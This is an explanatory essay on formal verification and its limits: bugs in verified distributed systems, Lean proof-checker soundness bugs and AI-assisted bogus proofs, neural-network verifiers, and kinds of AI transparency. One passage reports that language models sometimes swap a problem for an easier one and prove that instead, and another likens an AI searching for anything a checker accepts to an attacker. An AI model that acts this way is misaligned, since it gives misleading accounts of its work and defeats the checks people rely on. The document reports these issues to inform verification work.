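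Pike was describing his own team's work, and his word "mostly" allows for exceptions. He also pointed out that the proofs did not cover Make, the tool the team used to assemble its software. Make consists of 25,000 lines of unverified C, and he compared relying on it to putting a skyscraper on quicksand. He recalled that the Space Shuttle's software group reached about two errors per million lines largely through its working culture, without formal verification, so proof is not the only way to get very reliable software. Pike thought the limiting factor was cost, and he hoped that methods like his would make such software cheaper.

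### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to find out where verified systems still fail. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even when messages are lost or a machine crashes. The procedures for doing this, called protocols, are hard to program correctly, and all three systems had machine-checked proofs.

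In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems have many. They found 16 bugs elsewhere, 11 of them in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for instance, regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. A user could also make the server carry out two commands instead of one by putting a line break in a request. The proofs assumed that the surrounding code handled such cases correctly.

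Two bugs were in specifications. Servers sometimes receive the same request twice, because the network duplicates it or the sender tries again, and a server should carry out a request such as a bank transfer only once. IronFleet's program did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. When the researchers changed seven lines of code to disable this protection, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. As with the pump's clock hour, competent people had understood the same requirement differently.

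The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

The interface code and specifications where these bugs occurred were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted base. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs, so verifying more of a system probably helps. Ordinary testing helps too. The study's tests, which targeted the boundary between verified and unverified code, automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

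Three prototypes are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems that engineers have checked by other methods with the same resources. The study by Fonseca and colleagues is good evidence that the proofs removed the bugs they targeted. It did not make the comparison Jones describes, so it is poor evidence that the proofs were worth the money.

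Many companies verify only a design, which leaves a larger gap because the proof does not cover the code that somebody later writes from that design. Raft, the protocol in Verdi, has a public formal specification, and programmers write their own versions of it by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in several of these versions. Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in finding bugs, but it also says there would be vastly more without a formal specification.

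### Objections in principle

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program proofs in 1979, when there were few to examine. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, exposing mistakes along the way. They thought proofs about programs would never go through this process because they are long and dull, and nobody would want to read them.

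Proof checkers resolve much of the objection that people won't scrutinize long program proofs, since a checker goes through all 200,000 lines without skipping any. But the objection still applies to specifications. A checker cannot establish whether "any clock hour" in a specification is what the doctors meant. People have to read the specification to find that out, and an obscure specification will get far less scrutiny than a famous theorem.

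The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about an abstract object, such as an algorithm or an idealised machine, but a running program is a physical process in a particular computer. Logic alone cannot establish how a physical object, such as the pump's worn valve, will behave. That requires observation, which is always fallible.

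Fetzer was right that proofs cannot give certainty about physical systems, but the same is true of all the mathematics in engineering. Bridge designers are still right to calculate loads, even though a beam may be weaker than its rated strength. Engineers can also leave fewer assumptions to check by observation if they prove the compiler correct, as Leroy's team did, and then model the processor. Some assumptions always remain, and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were close to the boundary between what had been proved and what had been assumed.

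MIRI, which hoped for mathematical guarantees about AI, conceded similar points in 2013. Its main example was an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The user keeps two large prime numbers secret and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Rabin proved that anyone who could reverse this could also factor n into the two primes. No one knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so people called the system "provably secure".

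This label was misleading because the proof assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved, and leaves out some things an attacker might do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose.

For example, suppose n is 77, which is 7 × 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave this remainder, so the user cannot tell which number the attacker picked and might send back 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker has found one of the secret primes. If the user sends back 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again. The attack follows from Rabin's own theorem, which implies that anyone who can get messages decrypted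 can factor n.

Proofs can also contain plain mistakes. Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital-signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme. The proof contained an error nobody had noticed. A proof checker could have caught this error, but it would not have revealed to Rabin that attackers can ask for decryptions.

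MIRI concluded that proofs can raise confidence without making it complete. It also said that a "Friendly AI", its term for advanced AI that reliably benefits people, might work with a proof and definitely would not work without one. Its examples support the first claim, but the second is much harder to defend, since complicated systems such as the Shuttle's software have worked well without proofs. MIRI thought that everyone's future would depend on a self-improving AI, which is a good reason to want a proof but doesn't show that an AI without one would fail.

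### Proofs written by machines

The 20 person-years spent on seL4 help to explain why few companies verify their software. Even in pure mathematics, formalising a proof (rewriting it so a machine can check every step) used to be very slow. In 2025, Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* quoted the mathematician Floris van Doorn as saying that a one-page textbook proof took several days or weeks, even with all the concepts already in the computer.

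Language models have made formalising proofs much faster. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's proof of it fills 129 pages. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised a complete proof in Lean, a widely used proof language with its own checker. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Claude wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected it to take years.

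Later that year, a start-up called Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that mathematicians have been extending since 2005. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,000 lines a page. The agents worked in parallel, found many of their own tasks, and had to preserve the links between results that build on one another. Axiom was not sure at first that this would work. Anyone checking new work in algebraic geometry can now build on this formalisation.

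Models can also write proofs about software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Using a supporting program called Aria, the model proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate results, in Iris's four core modules without human help, and another 217 about the Rust programming language's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a different collection, of which earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

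These results are impressive, but people had already worked out which lemmas to prove, and that is a large part of verification. Iris is also a public project, and the model may have seen some of its published proofs in training. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a task with less of this help. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, started from descriptions of algorithms in scientific papers and produced verified versions of more than thirty, with people reviewing the work. Sometimes every part of a program passed separately but the complete program failed.

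Machines can also write specifications. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an automatic process that generated 2,045 programs from programming-contest problems, along with 11,533 candidate specifications, and then looked for a proof or a refutation of each. A refutation is useful because it shows that the program violates the specification. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may not be what anyone wanted, as with the old pump program, which would meet its clock-hour specification.

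One way to avoid writing a new specification is to use an existing program as the standard. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the original. This works well if people already trust the original. The proof establishes only equivalence, so if the original has a bug in its results, the faster version will have the same bug.

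Several companies now want to verify ordinary software on a large scale. Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that Axiom, Anthropic, OpenAI and others hope to do in hours or days what takes experts years. The introduction to *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast with Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon, predicts an opportunity to rewrite much of society's software. These are hopes, and Metz points out that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it to prove theorems. Software is messier than mathematics, and someone must first specify how each application should behave.

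### A flawed checker and a wrong statement

If nobody reads the proofs, people have to rely on the checker. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives the usual reason for confidence. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel does, and the kernel is a small program that experts have examined closely, so it does not matter how strange or unpredictable the model's attempts are. (A proof checker's kernel has nothing to do with an operating-system kernel like seL4.)

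In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a second checker that another programmer had written independently in another language.

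*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what happened. Lean allows users to define new types of data, and a definition may take other expressions as parameters. In some nested definitions, unused parameters disappeared before the kernel had checked them. By putting an invalid expression in that position, Kumar's code could prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug let this expression through. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed in a newer version, and Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of the report.

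A week earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up strings of text.

Errors like these remain a risk even with two independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is fair for accidental mistakes, but Kumar's code combined two different bugs, so it did not need both checkers to have the same one. He had produced the code with AI assistance and could not rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda's bug. A system that searches for anything the checkers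 will accept is more like an attacker than a careless mathematician, so multiplying two small error rates greatly understates the risk.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that a smaller kernel is the better protection. Lean's kernel handles complicated kinds of definition directly, whereas systems such as HOL Light construct them from a few basic principles, so a mistake in constructing them cannot produce a contradiction. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth running, but this does not justify keeping the first one complicated.

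Reviewers could find the trick in Kumar's disproof by reading it, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Its author has offered to bet that a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

Even a perfect checker would not solve the separate problem of a wrongly translated statement. In 2025, someone offered a Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture, and users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) noticed that the formal statement did not exclude zero. Half of zero is zero, so the sequence starting at zero never reaches 1, and the formal statement is false whether or not the conjecture is true.

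Definitions can hide a difference between what a theorem appears to state and what it actually states. Sonny, a pseudonymous author, published seven small Lean files in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, most of which appear to prove something absurd, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Some rely on an extra assumption, which an automatic check can list. But three of the seven change what the symbols or types mean, and both Lean's kernel and a separate checker accept them. Only someone who reads the definitions will notice. This can also happen unintentionally. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead.

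Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with Lean code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that some intermediate results differ. For example, OpenAI's paper claims that controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough to get a certain bound, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it proves less.

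They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but argue that it does not show that the paper's argument is correct. They make no claim about whether it is. In a simpler test, they gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a proof that factored it wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, which would have left the author thinking that the original proof was fine. They also argue that no computer can solve the general problem of translating mathematical texts faithfully. That result concerns all possible texts, and does not prevent careful readers from checking a particular sentence.

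A mismatch between the manual's explanation and the proof may not matter much to the pump's manufacturer. If the formal specification is right and the checker accepts a proof that the program meets it, the program meets the specification even if the manual gives different reasoning. But the mismatch matters to anyone who uses the explanation to predict what will happen when the pump changes.

Checker bugs and translation errors also leave people with different amounts of work. When developers repair a checker, they can rerun every earlier proof, and the repair protects everyone who uses it. A translation has to be checked separately for each new statement. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is short and an automatic comparison confirmed that Claude's version matched one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Stacks Project is harder because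 it contains many definitions and theorems that depend on one another. A badly wrong definition will often make later theorems impossible to prove, which gives some protection, but a definition that is only slightly too narrow could go unnoticed through all 16 million lines.

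## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Proofs about a trained neural network have one advantage over proofs about the drug pump. The network's parameters are fixed numbers, so anyone who has them knows exactly what calculation it performs, apart from rounding. Engineers can therefore prove statements of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that set". For the lift's camera, the region might be all pictures that differ from one photograph of a blocked doorway by at most one brightness step in each pixel. The set might be all outputs in which "blocked" scores higher than "clear". Even if the photograph has only 1,000 grey pixels, the region contains about 3^1,000 pictures, so nobody could test them all.

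A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a statement. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output falls outside the set (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). A verifier proves the statement by showing that no counterexample exists. If it finds one, engineers can study that failure.

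### A network with two units

Many networks consist mainly of units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and apply a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and adds the outputs of two units:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

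The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so y is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. The two units can't both output 1, because the first does so only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and the second only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it bounds the units as if they had separate inputs.

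Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1. Both differences are at most 1, so y never exceeds 1. But each further unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units may have as many as 2^300, a number with 91 digits.

A method called CROWN avoids much of this splitting by drawing straight lines above and below each unit's graph. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Putting the line in place of each unit gives

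y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

This bound is exact even without splitting, because the lines are written in terms of x1 and x2, which cancel. Bounds from lines are rarely exact. When z is 0, the line gives one half but the true output is 0, and such gaps add up from layer to layer. The best verifiers therefore start with lines and split on a unit only if the lines are too loose to settle the question.

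Loose bounds get worse quickly as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared CROWN's bounds with those of a version that used interval arithmetic for some intermediate steps. With two layers, the two sets of bounds agreed to within a ten-millionth. With four layers they differed by up to 6, and with six layers by nearly 800.

### Reluplex and the collision networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could handle. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers worried about fitting their table of advice, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, into certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses five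 numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, to score five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Their program, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as possible. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In the experiments, it always split on far fewer than the 300 units.

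Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property took an average of nearly three hours per network for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network's advice contradicted the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers said that retraining would deal with it.

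One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated it. They later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn. As with the pump's clock hour, the formal property wasn't quite what people wanted, even though it involved only a few physical quantities.

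These proofs also do not show that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft fly. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so it could not completely guarantee its answers because of rounding errors.

### What verifiers can prove now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams with 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy set. Three tools answered all 186 questions about them, with a limit of less than two minutes per question.

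The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on seven sets give an idea of what is possible:

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice for given distances, angles and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
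| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | Limits broken by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | Same class for a sentence and its paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |

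How hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on what kinds of calculation it performs and how many of its units could be either active or inactive for inputs within the region. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for it.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are hard to verify because many of their operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of this problem had to use unusually shallow and narrow transformers, with two or three layers, and replace one standard operation with an easier one. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about them, but the designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false report of a proof would probably have gone unnoticed.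 ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems. Until another tool confirms ACT's proofs, 123 is the safer figure for the number of questions proved.

The regions of inputs that these proofs cover are often tiny. In one set of test cases, a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and the best tools proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 cases. A camera in a lift would probably move further than that every time the doors closed. These proofs also don't show that the label is correct. If the network labels a photograph of a blocked doorway "clear", the proof shows that it makes the same mistake on every picture in the region.

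For the traffic signs, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found 36 cases in which a small change to the pixels changes the label. These counterexamples are useful to know about before the network is used in a car, and they are easy to confirm by running the network on them.

It is harder to confirm that a verifier is right when it reports a proof. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, and one had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such errors, and in the long term they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate checker can test. Such proofs would be useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers made with Claude Code in two months. Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, but independently checked proofs would be better evidence that its results are correct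 than its record in one competition.

### Computation and language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16 and two million times as many as the competition's small transformers. Language models also produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possibilities for the first two alone. A proof about a whole answer would have to cover every continuation the model might produce.

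In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to GPT-2, a real language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They took a sentence, allowed synonyms for its words, and enclosed the lists of numbers that represent these words in a continuous region. They could then verify, for each layer separately, how closely it is matched by a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. They could not carry the region through the whole model, because verifiers do not yet scale that far.

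Some properties can't be proved even with more computing power, because they are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases, so a verifier could not prove in those cases that the prediction stays the same.

Memory is another limit, because a verifier has to store much more than the network's parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed nearly 27 gigabytes to verify a batch of inputs to a network with about 4 gigabytes of parameters. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed, but loosened the bounds for deeper networks. Splitting only the stored parameters left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. Neither method reduces the number of cases to check.

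Other researchers are working on the mathematics. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) aim to verify transformers more precisely. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks towards verifying language models using weighted automata, simple machines that move between states and attach a number to each move. Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex, so it is reasonable to expect them to handle much larger language models in future, though they would still need a property to prove.

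### Nobody can specify a harmful answer

Proving that a language model never gives harmful answers requires a formal specification of harm in terms of input and output tokens, and nobody knows how to write one. The sentence "Bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas when mixed" could warn a cleaner or help a poisoner. Whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, neither of which is in the text. This problem is separate from the amount of computation a proof requires. Even if a computer could run the model on every possible prompt of up to 1,000 words and list all the answers, someone would still have to specify which ones are harmful.

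For the sentence classifiers in the competition, researchers approximated the set of sentences that share a meaning. One group of sentences asks whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. The researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence, some by altering letters or words and others with a language model. They used another model to turn each paraphrase into a list of numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checked whether a small network gave the same answer everywhere in the box.

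This property is precise, and tools settled all 1,080 cases, but it is only loosely related to meaning. Paraphrases that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that do not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters and relies on an unverified model to turn sentences into numbers.

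Developers could instead train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the language model never produces an answer with a score above one half. This would be a formal specification, but it would replace "harmful" with "scored as harmful by the second network". Any harmful answer that the second network scored too low would satisfy the specification, so the second network would become part of the trusted base.

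Narrower properties are easier to specify, such as "The answer never contains a card number from this list." But engineers can enforce such a rule without proving anything about the model. A short verified program, much like Fisher's monitor, can check each answer for the listed card numbers before anyone sees it.

Filtering a network's outputs doesn't work everywhere. A collision-avoidance system has to give some advice within seconds, so a filter that blocks bad advice also has to supply a better alternative. A proof about the network itself is more useful for systems like this. The specification is also easier to write, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds instead of sentences.

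### Probabilistic bounds and easier networks

One way to avoid the computation that exact proofs require is to settle for a statement about most inputs. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, can do this with a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, engineers run the network on n randomly chosen inputs and record the largest output. They then choose one more input in the same way. Each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new output exceeds the recorded one is at most 1/(n + 1), or one in a thousand after 999 runs.

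This works for a network of any size because nobody has to look inside it, but it has the same weakness as other random testing. In the two-unit network, the largest of 999 outputs will typically be about 0.97, and only about one random input in a thousand will produce a larger one. An attacker can produce a larger one every time by choosing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

Another response is to train networks that are easier to verify. Certified training reduces mistakes on the training examples, but it also calculates bounds on the network's output during training and adjusts the parameters to improve the worst result those bounds allow. The trained network tends to have tighter bounds, so a verifier can prove more about it.

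This usually makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied the competition with networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. In the table below, a brightness step is 1/255 of the full range. The certified share is the percentage of test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the label.

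| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Correct on ordinary pictures | Certified | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Protection against larger changes lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points. At two steps, the wider network was slightly more accurate but harder to verify, even with 1,000 seconds for each picture. A manufacturer would have to decide whether a camera that is wrong more often, but provably steady, makes the lift safer. It probably wouldn't make the doorway safer, because the dangerous changes there are arms and dogs' leads rather than slightly brighter pixels.

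### Replacing the network with code

If a network has learned a procedure that people could write down, engineers can try to extract it and rewrite it as an ordinary program. They can then verify the program and discard the network. Tegmark and Omohundro included this idea in their 2023 proposal. It has an advantage over verifying the network because engineers only have to show that the program meets the specification, not that it behaves exactly like the network.

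Researchers have trained restricted transformers that they can convert automatically into readable programs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) is about producing and verifying such programs. The approach should work best for tasks with a short exact solution, such as sorting a list. It is less promising for the lift's camera, because there may be no short set of rules for recognising a child's arm. A program with as many conditions as the network has parameters might satisfy a specification, but people would find it no easier to understand than the network.

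Engineers who want to keep the network and use the program to explain it must show that the two match. Ladner and Althoff's work on GPT-2 gives an idea of how hard this is. They retrained the simpler network with verification in mind, which lowered the proven upper bound on the mismatch by about 90%. That is a big improvement, but it covers only one layer of an old model and a limited region around each sentence.

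### Proofs from an explanation

Understanding how a network works can also make proofs about it much shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small single-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

Suppose a network is trained to output the largest number in a list of four, each from 0 to 63. Researchers could prove how accurate it is by running it on all 64^4 lists, or about 17 million. That is feasible, but there are more than 10^36 lists of 20 numbers. Now suppose the researchers have found that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. If this explanation were exact, they could instead check that the larger number gets more weight in each of the 2,016 possible pairs and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. The amount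 of checking would hardly depend on the length of the list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write a verifier program that takes the network's parameters and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. They want this minimum to be as high as possible and the calculation as short as possible. The method also tests the explanation, because a poor one leads to a minimum too low to be useful or a calculation nearly as long as trying every input.

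Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, although they called the evidence preliminary. The main difficulty was what they call compounding structureless errors. A real network follows the explanation only approximately, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could exploit. If each of ten steps may be off by 0.1, most of the errors may cancel in practice, but the proof has to allow for all of them adding up to 1. In a network with many layers, this allowance can easily grow so large that the guarantee is worthless.

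The transformers in this study also lacked the layers of ordinary units that make up much of a normal language model. The researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying. They suggest that future work might give up worst-case guarantees and estimate how the errors typically combine. This could make the method practical for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof. Even a complete proof would give only an average accuracy, so it would not rule out a disastrous answer to one prompt. The proof would also need an exact definition of a correct answer, which is easy for the largest number in a list and much harder for medical advice.

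## How transparency bears on safety

A proof based on an explanation of a network works only if the explanation is nearly exact. People can also use a rougher explanation directly, to find faults or predict what the network will do in untested situations. This is why advocates of high assurance ask for transparency, but people use the word "transparency" for four different things.

### Four kinds of transparency

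Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that recommends drug doses, and asks the manufacturer to be transparent about it. The manufacturer could offer:

- disclosure, by publishing what it did, such as which data it trained the system on and which tests it ran;
- access, by handing over the parameters and the program that runs them;
- understanding, by showing which calculations inside the system lead from a patient's details to a dose;
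- self-explanation, by having the system write its reasons next to each dose.

The hospital can have any of these without the others. If the manufacturer publishes a file with every parameter in it, access is complete, and anyone can run the system, modify it or apply a verifier to it. But the file does not show what data the manufacturer used, and a doctor cannot learn why the system recommended 10 units by reading billions of numbers. MIRI gives a more extreme example, a working computer emulation of a human brain. People could search every bit of it, but it would still be mostly a black box, because nobody knows how brains work. Publishing the file ends secrecy, which is only one of the two reasons Rudin (2018) gives in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for why a model can be a black box. The other is that the model is too complicated to comprehend.

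Now suppose the system is a logical program with 100,000 readable rules, such as "If the patient's kidneys are weak, halve the dose". If a dose looks wrong, an engineer can list the rules that produced it, perhaps forty of them, and find the mistake. Predicting whether the program will ever recommend a dangerous dose is much harder, because rules interact, as Boden warned, and 100,000 rules form about 5 billion pairs. People can therefore understand individual decisions quite well, but hardly understand the program's overall behaviour. However, because the rules have exact meanings, a computer can search for contradictions between them, which no one can do with the parameter file.

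A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Courts in the United States use a secret commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simpler model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses it. She shows that ProPublica's method could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but she does not show that COMPAS ignores it.

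An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. One way to check is to change the factor it mentions, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Doing this for COMPAS would require access to the program. ProPublica's explanation came from a separate model, but a system's explanation of itself can also be unfaithful. For example, a dosing system might attribute a dose to the patient's weight when changing the weight makes no difference to the dose.

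Disclosure is the easiest thing for governments to require. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei supported requiring AI companies to publish their safety practices, including how they examine the insides of their models before release. He opposed making these examinations compulsory for now, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. A disclosure rule also doesn't settle whether outsiders can judge what a company discloses.

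### Muehlhauser's argument and his doubts about it

Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI is mainly about understanding. It starts from the claim that inspecting a system allows checks that testing does not, such as the proof about the lift controller.

The most capable methods tended to be the least transparent. Nusser, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that decision trees, rule systems and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well than neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Muehlhauser thought that reliability should take priority over capability in safety-critical systems, and especially in AGI, so he suggested investing more in transparent methods and in making opaque ones easier to interpret. In 2013, researchers were already trying to extract readable rules from trained networks, but their techniques were still primitive.

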